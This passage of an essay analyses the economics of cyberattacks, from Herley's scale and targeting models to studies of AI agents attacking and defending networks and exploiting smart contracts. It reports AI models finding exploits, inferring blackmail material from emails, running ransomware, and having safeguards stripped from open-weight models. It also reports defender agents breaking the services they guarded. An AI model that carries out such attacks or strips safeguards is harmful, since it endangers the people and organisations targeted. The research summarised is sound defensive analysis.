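According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC observed in March 2026 that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI systems still struggled with long sequences of actions after entry and left warning signals when defences were active. Both findings predate the Astra models, which may be stealthier and may also be fast enough for stealth to matter less. The median intruder in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for 14 days. A 15-hour attack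 would be over long before then, although a noisy agent would probably set off alarms sooner than that intruder did.

### Attackers against live defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI attacker does when an AI defender is working during the attack. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its objectives without a defender, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with one. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive set-up reduced the attacker's success from 100% to 0%. The defender did less well in a simulated company, where it slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

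The intruder's dilemma has a weakness, because a defender who spots one sign of an intruder can still fail to stop the attack. On the same company network, a smaller AI model took over the defence and noticed the attacker ten times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 had. But it failed to replace the stolen credentials and locked itself out of machines it was supposed to protect. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

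Responding to an attack can also do harm, because a defender can stop almost any attack by shutting everything down. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured this in a contest on the training platform Hack The Box. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's, and it lost points whenever its services went down. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The matches produced 46 results for each role.

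| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders appear far ahead of attackers if patching one vulnerability counts as success. That lead disappeared when defenders also had to keep every service running. The attackers' success rate of 28.3% was not significantly different from the defenders' rates of 23.9% and 15.2%. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability.

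This is weaker evidence of parity than it seems. With so few matches, the first comparison is compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. The two sides also faced different standards. Attackers succeeded by getting in, the first step on the route, while the strictest test for defenders required them to do everything right. Of the 13 attackers who got in, only six captured the secret file that proved access to a user's account, and only one gained full control of the machine, a success rate of about 2% across all attackers. But some defenders passed the strictest test only because the attacker failed without being stopped.

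The 15-minute limit on each match probably hurt the attackers most, since a long sequence of steps takes time. Real defenders also rarely have to find and repair a flaw that quickly. All the machines ran Linux, and people sometimes had to redirect agents that got stuck. The agents ran on software from Alias Robotics, where two of the seven authors worked, and Balassone and colleagues ended by urging defenders to adopt that software. Alias Robotics also took part in the study of live defenders, so neither study was independent of the company.

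The contest gave both sides the same model and the same freedom to use it, which may be its least realistic feature. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The broken services suggest one reason. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes somebody else's server, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on systems its patients depend on.

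## Choosing victims and making a profit

An attacker who can get into a system and reach the goal still has to choose a victim, and a criminal also has to make a profit. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley ask why ordinary internet users aren't all hacked every day if a defence is only as strong as its weakest link. In one survey, 90% of people shared passwords across accounts, and 14% had never changed their banking password. In 2009, 80% of users were running unpatched versions of Flash, a browser plug-in. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year.

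Part of the answer is that there are too few attackers for most people to have one who studies them and keeps trying until something works. Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), counted two billion internet users. Even with two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers worldwide, users would outnumber attackers a thousand to one. Most people therefore face attackers who try the same thing on everybody.

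### Attacking a crowd

An attacker who is after one particular person looks for the attack with the best chance of success for its cost. That attack goes through the person's weakest link, and Florêncio and Herley agreed that someone facing such an attacker can't afford to neglect any defence. A mass attacker has to choose one attack for the whole crowd. If it reaches *N* people, the expected profit is

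(1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + … + *p*_N*g*_N) − *C*(*N*)

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the first person falls for the attack, and *g*₁ is what the attacker gains if that happens. *C*(*N*) is the total cost, and *s* is the chance that a bank or another service stops the fraud afterwards. Each person's precautions lower their own *p*, so the attacker's income depends on the precautions of everyone in the crowd. This is a sum-of-effort defence, though not literally a sum, because extra effort by someone already immune changes nothing.

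Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password. For 1% of people, a program can find the dog's name on a social network, and for 1% it can find the bank username. If these facts are unrelated, the attack opens one account in a million. If that account holds $100, somebody who already knows which account it is can easily take the money, but a mass attacker has to try a million people to get it. If 100 attackers try this and share the proceeds, each can expect $1.

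Independence matters as much here as in the formula for the maxim. If the same people use their dog's name as a password, write about the dog online and choose obvious usernames, the attack could open 10,000 accounts in a million, and a lone attacker would make $1 million. Florêncio and Herley invented the percentages for illustration, so the example shows how an attack can be unprofitable but doesn't prove that this one is.

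Careless people also benefit from other people's care. If nearly everyone chooses a good password, guessing common passwords stops being worthwhile, and the few who still use "abcdefg" become safer without doing anything. Attacks can be unprofitable even when everyone is careless, provided that people are careless in different ways. If one person uses a dog's name, another a football team and a third a wedding date, an attacker needs a separate method for each. Everyone then has a hole, but none is common enough to be worth exploiting. Software usually lacks this variety of weaknesses.

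Banks also protect accounts by detecting fraud. A bank may check for logins from unusual places, transfers to strangers and payments from accounts that rarely make any, and a single alarm can be enough to stop a theft. Better fraud detection protects every customer against every way of stealing a password, so Florêncio and Herley thought it might be a better investment for a bank than helping customers prevent password theft.

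Attackers also compete for the same victims. Florêncio and Herley cite a study in which 71.8% of the computers infected with one piece of malware had at least one other infection. *Small World*, a paper on this competition, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one attacker would alone, and that the loss grows as victims become rarer. Schneier, in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, highlighted a comparison with fishing, where new boats keep arriving until there is little profit left for anyone. Since overfishing involves too many boats, the comparison explains why many criminals earn little more convincingly than it explains why most users are left alone.

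Attackers may pass up a profitable attack if a better one is available. In 2010, researchers showed that a criminal could use a stolen European payment card without knowing its PIN. Florêncio and Herley doubted that criminals would bother, since shops in Europe also accepted American cards, which had no such protection. Such safety lasts only as long as the easier target does. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore model a defender who faces many threats and doesn't know which is cheapest for the attacker. The defender blocks the one that attackers are using, and the attackers move to the next. Fraud moved in this way after Britain introduced PINs for card payments. In their model, a defender can rationally leave some holes open until somebody exploits them, but has to keep watching.

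### Attacks that scale

Herley reduced the attacker's accounts to one condition:

E{*G*} − *C* > 0

E{*G*} is the average gain per attack, including failed attacks. *C* is the average cost, including finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money. As in the work-averse model, the constraint disappears if attacks cost nothing.

Herley disputed the common assumption that cybercrime costs attackers nothing. If attacks were free, he argued, they would hit every target continuously, and the puzzle about spam would be why there is so little of it. A program may find dozens of victims in a day, but somebody had to set it up, and there is no reason to expect it to find dozens more every day.

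An attack is scalable if reaching twice as many people adds little to its cost:

*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*)

Phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, are scalable, as are viruses and web pages that infect visitors through browser flaws. When Herley presented the idea, Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quoted the resulting advice for criminals: "you attack everyone as often as possible." But nobody can reach millions of people unnoticed, so these attacks alert defenders and attract imitators.

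Most known types of attack don't scale, because they require work for each victim. A thief who reads passwords over people's shoulders has to be near them. Guessing the answer to a security question may require finding out where somebody went to school. In the "stuck in London" scam, a criminal takes over an account and writes to the owner's friends, pretending to be stranded abroad. The criminal then has to keep up the conversation. Even the Nigerian scam, which begins with millions of identical emails promising a fortune, requires slow individual work once somebody replies.

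Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares Carl, a mass attacker, with Klara, who attacks one victim at a time. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it broke even, Carl also spent $2,800. If Klara spends an hour on each victim and values her time at the minimum wage, she can attack 386 people on the same budget, while Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many.

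Personal attention makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but not by nearly that much. In an experiment that Herley cites, ordinary phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients, and personalized ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many.

Klara compares better with Carl at the success rates of real spam, which are far below 16%. Herley reports a rate of eight in 100 million for spam selling medicines. At that rate, Carl's 350 million emails would produce 28 sales, and Klara could match them by persuading 28 of her 386 people, or about 7%. Herley accepted that a higher success rate might sometimes make up for Klara reaching so few people. But mass attackers drive down the price of whatever they steal, while Klara's time costs as much as before.

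Klara therefore does better to look for victims who are worth much more than average. This works only if value is concentrated in a few people and she can see who they are. Wealth and fame are both very concentrated, which helps her but also means she should ignore nearly everybody else. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at less than 2%. That looks too low, but the argument holds as long as most people fall below the average.

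Carl could try to combine scale with targeting by personalizing his emails automatically. If this made them 4.5 times as effective, it would pay only if it added less than three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email. In 2010, that limit ruled out any human involvement, but *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicts that AI will let attacks be both broad and deep.

### Finding the profitable few

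Since Klara can't attack everyone, she needs signs that tell her who is worth attacking, such as a job title or an address in a rich district. Let *d* be the share of people who are profitable to attack, and let *T* be the share of her attacks that must succeed for her to stay in business. Suppose that a sign appears in a share *v* of the profitable people and a share *u* of the others. If she attacks everyone with the sign in a population of *N*, she has *dvN* successes and (1 − *d*)*uN* failures. She therefore needs

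*dv* / (*dv* + (1 − *d*)*u*) ≥ *T*

which rearranges to

*v*/*u* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*) / (*d*(1 − *T*))

When *d* and *T* are both small, the right-hand side is close to *T*/*d*, so the sign must be about *T*/*d* times as common among profitable people as among the rest.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is profitable and that one attack in 20 must succeed. Then *T*/*d* is 500, or 526 without the approximation. In a city of a million people, 100 are profitable. If the sign picks out 50 of them, it can pick out at most 950 of the other 999,900.

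Few signs are that good. Herley compares them with mammograms, which detect 94% of cancers and raise a false alarm in 6.5% of cases without cancer, a ratio of about 14.5. If Klara had a sign that good, only about one attack in 700 would succeed.

The same article uses an example to show that signs of profitability become less reliable when profitable people are rarer, but its arithmetic is wrong. Suppose that certain signs make a person 90% likely to be profitable when 1% of the population is. If only one person in 100,000 is profitable, the same signs make the probability about 0.9%. Herley's manuscript, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives it as 0.09%, and the published article repeats the error.

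The mistake comes from treating the probability as proportional to *d*, which works only while the probability is small, and here it reaches 90%. Using odds avoids the problem. At *d* = 1%, the odds that a random person is profitable are 1 to 99, and the signs raise them to 9 to 1. The signs must therefore be 9 × 99 = 891 times as common among profitable people as among everyone else. At *d* = 1/100,000, the starting odds are 1 to 99,999, and multiplying them by 891 gives odds of about 1 to 112. An attacker using these signs would succeed about ten times as often as Herley calculated, though still much less often than one time in 20.

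Klara can improve her success rate by attacking only the people who look most promising, but she then misses most of the profitable ones. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley calculates how many. Suppose an attacker can tell a profitable person from an unprofitable one 90% of the time when shown one of each, and each success brings in nine times what a failed attack costs.

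| Share of people who are profitable | Share of those the attacker should attack | Victims as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8% | 8.18% |
| 1% | 34.0% | 0.34% |

When profitable people become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24. The attacker is equally skilled in both cases but has to be much more selective when there are more unprofitable people to avoid.

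Herley used this result to build a case that is almost the reverse of the maxim. In it, each of 10,000 weaknesses makes a different 0.01% of the population profitable to attack, so everybody has a hole. But each weakness needs its own attack and its own search for victims. If a success is worth 20 times the cost of an attack, the most profitable strategy reaches fewer than 1% of the population.

A large enough prize could change this, since an attacker who gains a thousand times the cost of an attack can afford many failures. Herley replied that such an attacker may go bankrupt first. If one attack in a thousand succeeds, there is a 37% chance that the first thousand all fail. At $20 an attack, the attacker would then have lost $20,000 without knowing whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. This is a good reason for a lone criminal to be cautious, but a gang with savings can cover the losses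 and keep attacking.

Better signs of which victims are profitable would also help attackers. Herley thought such signs were hard to find, because an attacker learns what profitable victims look like by studying many of them, and they are rare. Doctors can pool their cases, but criminals have less reason to share theirs, since a rival who learns where the victims are will go after them too.

The Nigerian scammers got around the problem by letting victims identify themselves. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although most people now associate such stories with fraud. Herley argued that this helps the scammers, because an absurd story puts off nearly everybody except the people most likely to pay. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with someone who eventually becomes suspicious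 wastes hours.

Defenders can exploit the same weakness. People who answer scam emails with no intention of paying use up the scammer's time. Herley also suggested that banks create phantom accounts that look real but contain no money, so that attackers waste a larger share of their work.

### Turning access into money

For some attackers, getting in is the whole aim. In 2012, hackers spent several hours taking over the journalist Mat Honan's accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone after his bank accounts. Herley thought Honan was almost certainly wrong about this, because anyone who tried to make money from the takeover would probably have been disappointed.

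A stolen bank password is worth less than the account's balance because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud. A thief therefore needs money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of passwords does. This would explain reports that stolen login details sold for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account.

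Other kinds of access paid even less. The figures that Herley collected date from around 2010:

| Source of income | Reported earnings |
|---|---|
| A network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam | $2.7 million |
| All spam | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| "Stuck in London" scams | $10 million |
| Fake antivirus software | $97 million |
| Selling infected computers in rich countries | $100–180 per thousand |

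At those prices, an infected computer was worth between 10 and 18 cents. Exploits in the Russian market that Allodi studied cost $3,000 on average, so a buyer would have had to infect and sell 17,000 to 30,000 computers to recover the price.

These numbers also help in deciding which defences matter most. Herley thought that everyone should defend against scalable attacks, because they reach everyone, and neglect attacks with few profitable victims, no good way to find them and no easy way to make money. Reading a screen over somebody's shoulder is one such attack. Some defences work by making an attack no longer scalable. A tiny charge for each email would hardly affect ordinary users but would ruin a spammer who sends 350 million.

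### How well the argument has aged

Critics could say that Herley is attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone believes that anything less than perfect security is useless. Herley conceded this, but complained that people who qualify the maxim rarely say which attacks a defender can ignore. The textbook that the principle of easiest penetration comes from also tells readers to protect things in proportion to their value, but it doesn't explain how, whereas the profit condition is at least specific enough to dispute.

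The economic argument is harder to test because outsiders seldom see an attacker's accounts. If an expected attack never comes, one can always conclude that it would have cost too much. IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017) covers Herley's criticism of other people's security claims as impossible to refute, and the same criticism could apply here. The best support for the argument is independent evidence of costs and prices, such as the price of infected computers.

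The average harm the argument explains isn't negligible either. If 5% of two billion users had an account hijacked each year, that would be 100 million people. Someone who faced an independent 5% risk each year would have about a 40% chance of being hijacked at least once in ten years.

An average is also little comfort to a target that is obviously valuable. Herley argued that being rich doesn't make somebody profitable to attack. Everybody knows who the richest people are, but a thief still has to get their money out irreversibly. This argument is more convincing for individuals than for companies, whose size and business are public and which may lose a great deal from a single break-in. Florêncio and Herley limited their model to consumers. They also left out attackers who aren't deterred by low resale prices because they want revenge or fame, or value a particular victim's secrets for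 reasons other than money, as state intelligence services do.

For criminals who do want money, the biggest change since 2010 is ransomware. Herley's low estimates of the value of access mostly assumed that the attacker had to use it to steal from a bank or send spam, or else sell it to another criminal. With ransomware, the attacker sells access back to the victim. Family photographs or a factory's production schedule may be worthless to everyone else, but their owner might pay a lot to recover them, and can pay in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse.

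Herley mentioned ransomware as a possible strategy but thought it worked best on people without good backups. That argument is weaker now that attackers also steal data and threaten to publish it, because a backup can't prevent publication.

Ransomware also loosens the targeting constraint, since many more victims have something they would pay to get back. Suppose one organization in ten is profitable to attack instead of one in 10,000. An attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts can then pick targets at random, because one attempt in ten succeeds on average. Criminals can also break in wherever it is easy and choose whom to extort after reading the victims' files, which are a much better guide to profitability than a job title or an address.

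Early ransomware attacks were indiscriminate, according to McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024) in *Ransomware Reloaded*. Lyne and MacColl (2025), in *It's time to move the ransomware conversation past big game hunting*, warn that if ransomware is now seen as a targeted crime, organizations that don't consider themselves prime targets may neglect the risk. SC Media likewise describes a volume market in which criminals prefer victims who will predictably pay. It adds that customers who depend on an attacked company's services can come under pressure to pay. An ordinary supplier can therefore be worth far more to an extortionist than its own finances suggest.

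This evidence fits Herley's view that criminals look for cheap, repeatable ways to make money. It fits much less well with the conclusion people might draw from that view, that an ordinary organization is safe because nobody would single it out.

The old earnings figures are now a poor guide. When Herley wrote, all the world's spammers together were earning tens of millions of dollars a year. *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes today's cybercrime as a billion-dollar threat to national security and counts some profit-seeking criminals among the most persistent attackers. It traces how criminals moved from small ransoms for family photo albums to stealing bank details from around 2007.

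However, totals like these need careful handling. The article that Schneier highlighted points out that errors in loss surveys nearly always push the estimate up, because nobody can report a loss below zero to cancel out an exaggerated one. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, one false claim of a $5,000 loss adds $1 billion to the national total. Even an accurate total would measure what victims lost, which can be much more than criminals gained. A hospital that refuses to pay a ransom may spend millions restoring its computers while the attacker earns nothing.

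## What cheap machine labour does to the attacker's accounts

Much of the profit argument depends on the price of human labour. On the budget that let Carl send 350 million emails, Klara could attack only 386 people, because each one took an hour of her time. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders have relied on skilled labour being expensive for more than a decade. Skilled attackers were scarce, so they either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran the same automated attack on everybody. If an AI agent can do Klara's hour of work for a few cents, she may no longer need to be so selective.

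### Breadth and depth at once

In May 2025, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues set out the attacker's accounts in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. The value of an attack is

(profit per exploit) × (number affected) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit)

The first term is what the attacker makes from each victim, minus the cost of getting the money out. Finding a flaw costs a lot even in a program with few users, so attackers have mostly ignored unpopular software. Once inside a computer, they have usually done the same thing to every victim, such as encrypting all the files, because they had no time to work out what each person would pay most to protect.

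If each affected machine earns the attacker ten cents and the cost of an exploit falls from $1,000 to $10, the attacker breaks even with 100 machines instead of 10,000. Having few users then no longer keeps a program safe. An AI model that reads the victim's files might also find something worth far more than ten cents. Carlini and colleagues therefore expected that attackers would no longer have to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one.

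One test was a search for passwords in half a million emails that 150 employees of the energy company Enron had sent and received. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its hits were correct. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the model $60–100, so the model was worth using only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents.

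They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars, a lot for one secret. The emails had been public for over twenty years, so the model may have been trained on them.

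The third experiment looked for flaws in 200 obscure browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. For $270, the model flagged 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed 19 of the flaws, three of them serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, or at least nine cents per user. Around 2010, criminals got about that much for an infected computer. The researchers also had to check every report by hand. They concluded that such attacks didn't yet pay but would once models became cheaper.

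Models have since become much cheaper and better. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found that the amount of text a Claude model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations, in roughly six months. In 2025, Carlini's team wrote that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. A year later, Mythos Preview had found thousands of such flaws and was building Windows exploits for about $2,000 each. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a hacking tool whose results improved 16- to 25-fold with the models released around the end of 2025.

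### When an attempt costs a hundredth as much

Cheaper attempts could greatly loosen the targeting constraint. In the earlier example, one person in 10,000 was profitable to attack and Klara needed one success in 20 attempts, so she had to find a sign about 500 times as common among profitable people as among everyone else. The one in 20 is her cost per attempt divided by her gain from a success, for instance $100 divided by $2,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1 and the gain stays the same, she needs only one success in 2,000, so the sign has to be only about five times as common.

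A sign as informative as a mammogram, which was useless to her before, would now make her attacks profitable. In a city of a million people, it would lead her to attack about 65,000. She would succeed with 94 of the 100 profitable ones, take $188,000 and spend $65,000. Almost everyone she attacked would be unprofitable, so many more people would face a targeted attack, though few would lose money. If the cost fell by another factor of five, she could attack the whole city without any sign and break even.

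The cost may not fall that far, because AI may do only part of the work. If a person still has to do a tenth of each attempt, the cost falls from $100 to about $11, and Klara needs one success in about 180 attempts. Her gain could also shrink. If the cost and the gain both fell a hundredfold, she would again need one success in 20.

Zhuo and colleagues add that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI, since an agent that fails or reports a flaw that doesn't exist wastes only a cheap attempt. This is right as long as nobody notices the failures. A bank that notices 1,999 failed attempts may learn from any of them how to stop the next one.

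### When the exploit is already money

Smart contracts are the best place to test these arguments, because an attacker who exploits one can often take its money directly. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built SCONE-bench, had OpenAI's GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Working in a simulation, where it could take no real money, the agent found two new flaws and built exploits for both.

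| | Total | Per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Cost of running the agent | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

Each contract cost $1.22 to examine, and nearly all of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. The 2,849 contracts were selected from 9.4 million launched on one blockchain in six months. To be included, a contract needed published source code and at least $1,000 in funds available for trading, among other criteria. As the cost of a scan falls, contracts with less money in them become worth examining.

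Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, give a formula for the expected profit from examining one contract:

ρ × *P* × *S* × *R* − *C*

Here ρ is the share of contracts with a usable flaw, and *P* is the chance of finishing before somebody else attacks. *S* is the chance that the AI model builds a working exploit, *R* is the average revenue and *C* is the cost of examining a contract. The GPT-5 scan produced two exploits from 2,849 contracts, so ρ × *S* is about 0.07%. If nobody else attacks first, the expected profit is about eight cents per contract.

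Gervais and Zhou tested six models on 36 real thefts from 2021 to 2025. The 432 runs cost between one cent and $3.59 each, and $335 in total. At least one run succeeded for 26 of the thefts. The best results added up to $9.33 million, though $8.59 million of that came from a single theft.

They also measured the effect of starting the search late. Their abstract gives the chance of success as 86–89% for an immediate start and 6–21% after a week, but these figures aren't comparable. The first range is only the chance of finishing in time, while the second also includes the chance that the model succeeds at all. Measured the same way, the success rate of the best model, o3-pro, falls from 46.5% to 21% after a week's delay, a loss of a little over half of its successes.

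The paper's text also overstates how profitable a late search would be. It says that o3-pro stays profitable after a 30-day delay if one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable. But Gervais and Zhou cap revenue at $20,000 per exploit, so after only a week's delay the expected revenue per contract is at most 0.001 × 0.21 × $20,000, or $4.20, while the cost is at least $6.59, including $3 for infrastructure. A caption in the same paper gives the rate as six vulnerable contracts in 1,000, at which the formula does allow a profit.

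*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, tested agents on 200 contracts that thieves had exploited. An agent running GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per contract, or less than $500 in total. One running DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents per contract, which is more than three-quarters of the money for less than a sixth of the cost.

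An attacker could not expect returns like these, because every contract in the test was vulnerable and the researchers told the agents which function had the flaw. If only one contract in 1,000 were vulnerable, an attacker would have to examine 200,000 to find 200 vulnerable ones, which would cost $478,000 at $2.39 each. This is still far below $57.4 million, but a real attacker would also have to find the flaws and reach the money before anyone else.

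Without such hints, agents can do much worse. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five agents up to six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. The best agent had scored 61.1% on an older benchmark of selected flaws. On the real incidents, agents often misunderstood how a contract depended on others or gave up after several failed transactions. This March 2026 result predates the strongest models now available, but it shows how much the success rate depends on the target and the tools.

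### What criminals have done with AI

Criminals have mostly used AI to do familiar work faster. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that attackers used language models mainly to gather information, write and repair malware, and produce phishing messages. Attackers rarely used the models for new kinds of attack.

AI has now carried out some attacks almost entirely by itself. In July 2026, JadePuffer became the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. Another attacker used an open-source tool that autonomously hacked Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Safeguards on commercial models may not prevent such attacks, because attackers can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and remove their safeguards.

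Much less is known about what AI has earned for criminals. A machine-run ransomware operation shows that the labour can be automated, but it is profitable only if victims pay more than it costs to run. Labour was never the main obstacle for the attackers behind the biggest documented thefts. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, attributing 89% of the year's reported losses from cryptocurrency hacks to North Korean hackers. Researchers told Bloomberg that AI may be helping these hackers choose their targets. If so, AI is improving Klara's signs, but we can't tell from these thefts how much of the money AI added.

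### Cashing out and competing

Cheap access doesn't guarantee a profit if it is still hard to turn into money. In November 2026, an attacker exploited the blockchain gaming project Fusionist and created about 10 quadrillion of its tokens. White reports in *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million* that the attacker got only about $1 million by selling them, because the sales drove the price on that blockchain almost to zero. Another estimate put the proceeds at $1.87 million. The money buyers had available limited the proceeds, and extra labour could not have changed that.

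Ordinary banking has similar limits. Carlini and colleagues had an AI agent make a $500 transfer on a bank's website for about $3 in usage fees. AI makes filling in the form cheaper, but a real thief would also have had to pass a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient, and would have needed somewhere safe to send it.

AI can help with some of this work, though. On one contract in SCONE-bench, GPT-5 took $1.12 million through a flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw because it looked for everything else the flaw affected. Ransomware attackers need no buyer except the victim, and a model that reads stolen files could help them set the highest ransom each victim would pay. The shortage of money mules therefore protects bank customers better than it protects a company with embarrassing files.

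Cheap labour also attracts rivals. GPT-5 found two flaws, and a real attacker independently exploited the smaller one four days later, taking about $1,000. Someone else rescued the money at risk from the larger one and returned it to its owners. An attacker who ran the same scan but missed out on only the smaller sum would have lost nearly $1,000 instead of making $218. The larger flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money, compared with about $2,500 in October.

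This competition limits what each attacker earns, but it doesn't protect the victim. A contract with a hole loses its money once whether one agent or fifty are looking for the hole, and probably sooner with fifty.

### Defenders can buy the same labour

Defenders can run the same models, and an owner needs to examine only their own systems. But Gervais and Zhou found that if one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, attackers break even when an exploit is worth $6,000, while defenders break even only at $60,000. Defenders in their analysis can earn bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. A bounty of a tenth of the money at risk would produce this tenfold gap.

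That calculation applies to an independent researcher who searches other people's contracts. An owner could lose the whole sum, so the owner's break-even point should be about the same as the attacker's. With $60,000 at stake and a one-in-1,000 chance of a usable flaw, the expected loss is $60, about ten times what the scan costs. Owners therefore have good reason to scan their contracts, but independent researchers have much less reason to do it for owners who don't.

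AI agents also find more flaws when they are told what to look for. Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers a study in which the company Cecuro gave an agent specialized instructions for checking financial contracts. That agent found 92% of the flaws. According to DigitalToday, a general coding agent using the same model found 34%. Cecuro was testing its own product, so the 92% needs confirmation, but attackers could write specialized instructions too.

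Fixing flaws is harder for defenders than finding them. In CyberChainBench, the best agent captured on average 43.7% of the original thief's profit, but only 23.4% of its patches stopped the theft without breaking legitimate transactions. The two scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that attacking is twice as easy. Like the agents on Hack The Box, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly stopped the attack by breaking the service. It blocked the theft in 98.9% of cases but kept legitimate transactions working in only 1.1%.

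Many smart contracts can't be patched after launch. Of the 541 in CyberChainBench, only 153 were designed to let the owner replace the code. The owners of the other 388 can't issue a patch that protects everyone at once, so they have to find the flaw before launch or move the money before a thief does. The maxim fits these contracts better than it fits software with automatic updates.

### The adversarial discount

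The two sides also react to each other's spending. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this with a formula for the chance of a breach:

*q* = *q*₀*h* / (*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ*ds*))

Here *q*₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, and *h* measures how much AI strengthens the attack. The defender's investment is *d*, δ is the protection each unit of it gives, and *s* measures how much the defender can learn from signs of attack. When attackers invest in AI, *h* rises, and δ falls because they learn to evade the defences. The adversarial discount is the share of the defender's effectiveness that attackers remove this way.

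Suppose *q*₀ is 20%, *d* is 4, and δ and *s* are both 1. The defender's investment reduces the chance of a breach to 4.8%. If attackers then use AI to double *h* and halve δ, the chance rises to 14.3%. The defender would have to raise *d* from 4 to 18 to get back to 4.8%. Defending is still worthwhile, since the chance would be 33% with no investment.

Bono compares the two sides with an "arms race ratio", the effect of a little more attacking AI divided by that of a little more defensive AI. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. The ratio rises as the defender invests more, partly because attackers have more defences to undermine, so the defender's early advantage can disappear. Under certain conditions, the race settles at a single level of spending on each side instead of escalating for ever.

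The number of places to attack matters too. Bono's harshest case has a fixed team of analysts who must divide their attention among *N* entry points. If *r* is the ratio for a single entry point before either side invests, the ratio for all of them is

*r* × *N* / (1 + γ(*N* − 1))

γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a warning at one entry point helps the defender detect attacks at the others. For example, a suspicious email might make an odd login elsewhere more significant. With 100 entry points and an *r* of 0.5, the ratio is 50 if warnings are never combined, 4.6 if γ is 0.1, and 0.5 if γ is 1. Linking even some of the warnings can therefore remove most of the attacker's advantage from having many ways in.

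The result doesn't fully rebut the maxim, because the overall chance of a breach still rises with the number of entry points, however well the defender links warnings. Bono also doesn't estimate the model's quantities from data. The model helps explain why buying more of the same defence may help less than expected, but it can't be used to determine which side is ahead in 2026.

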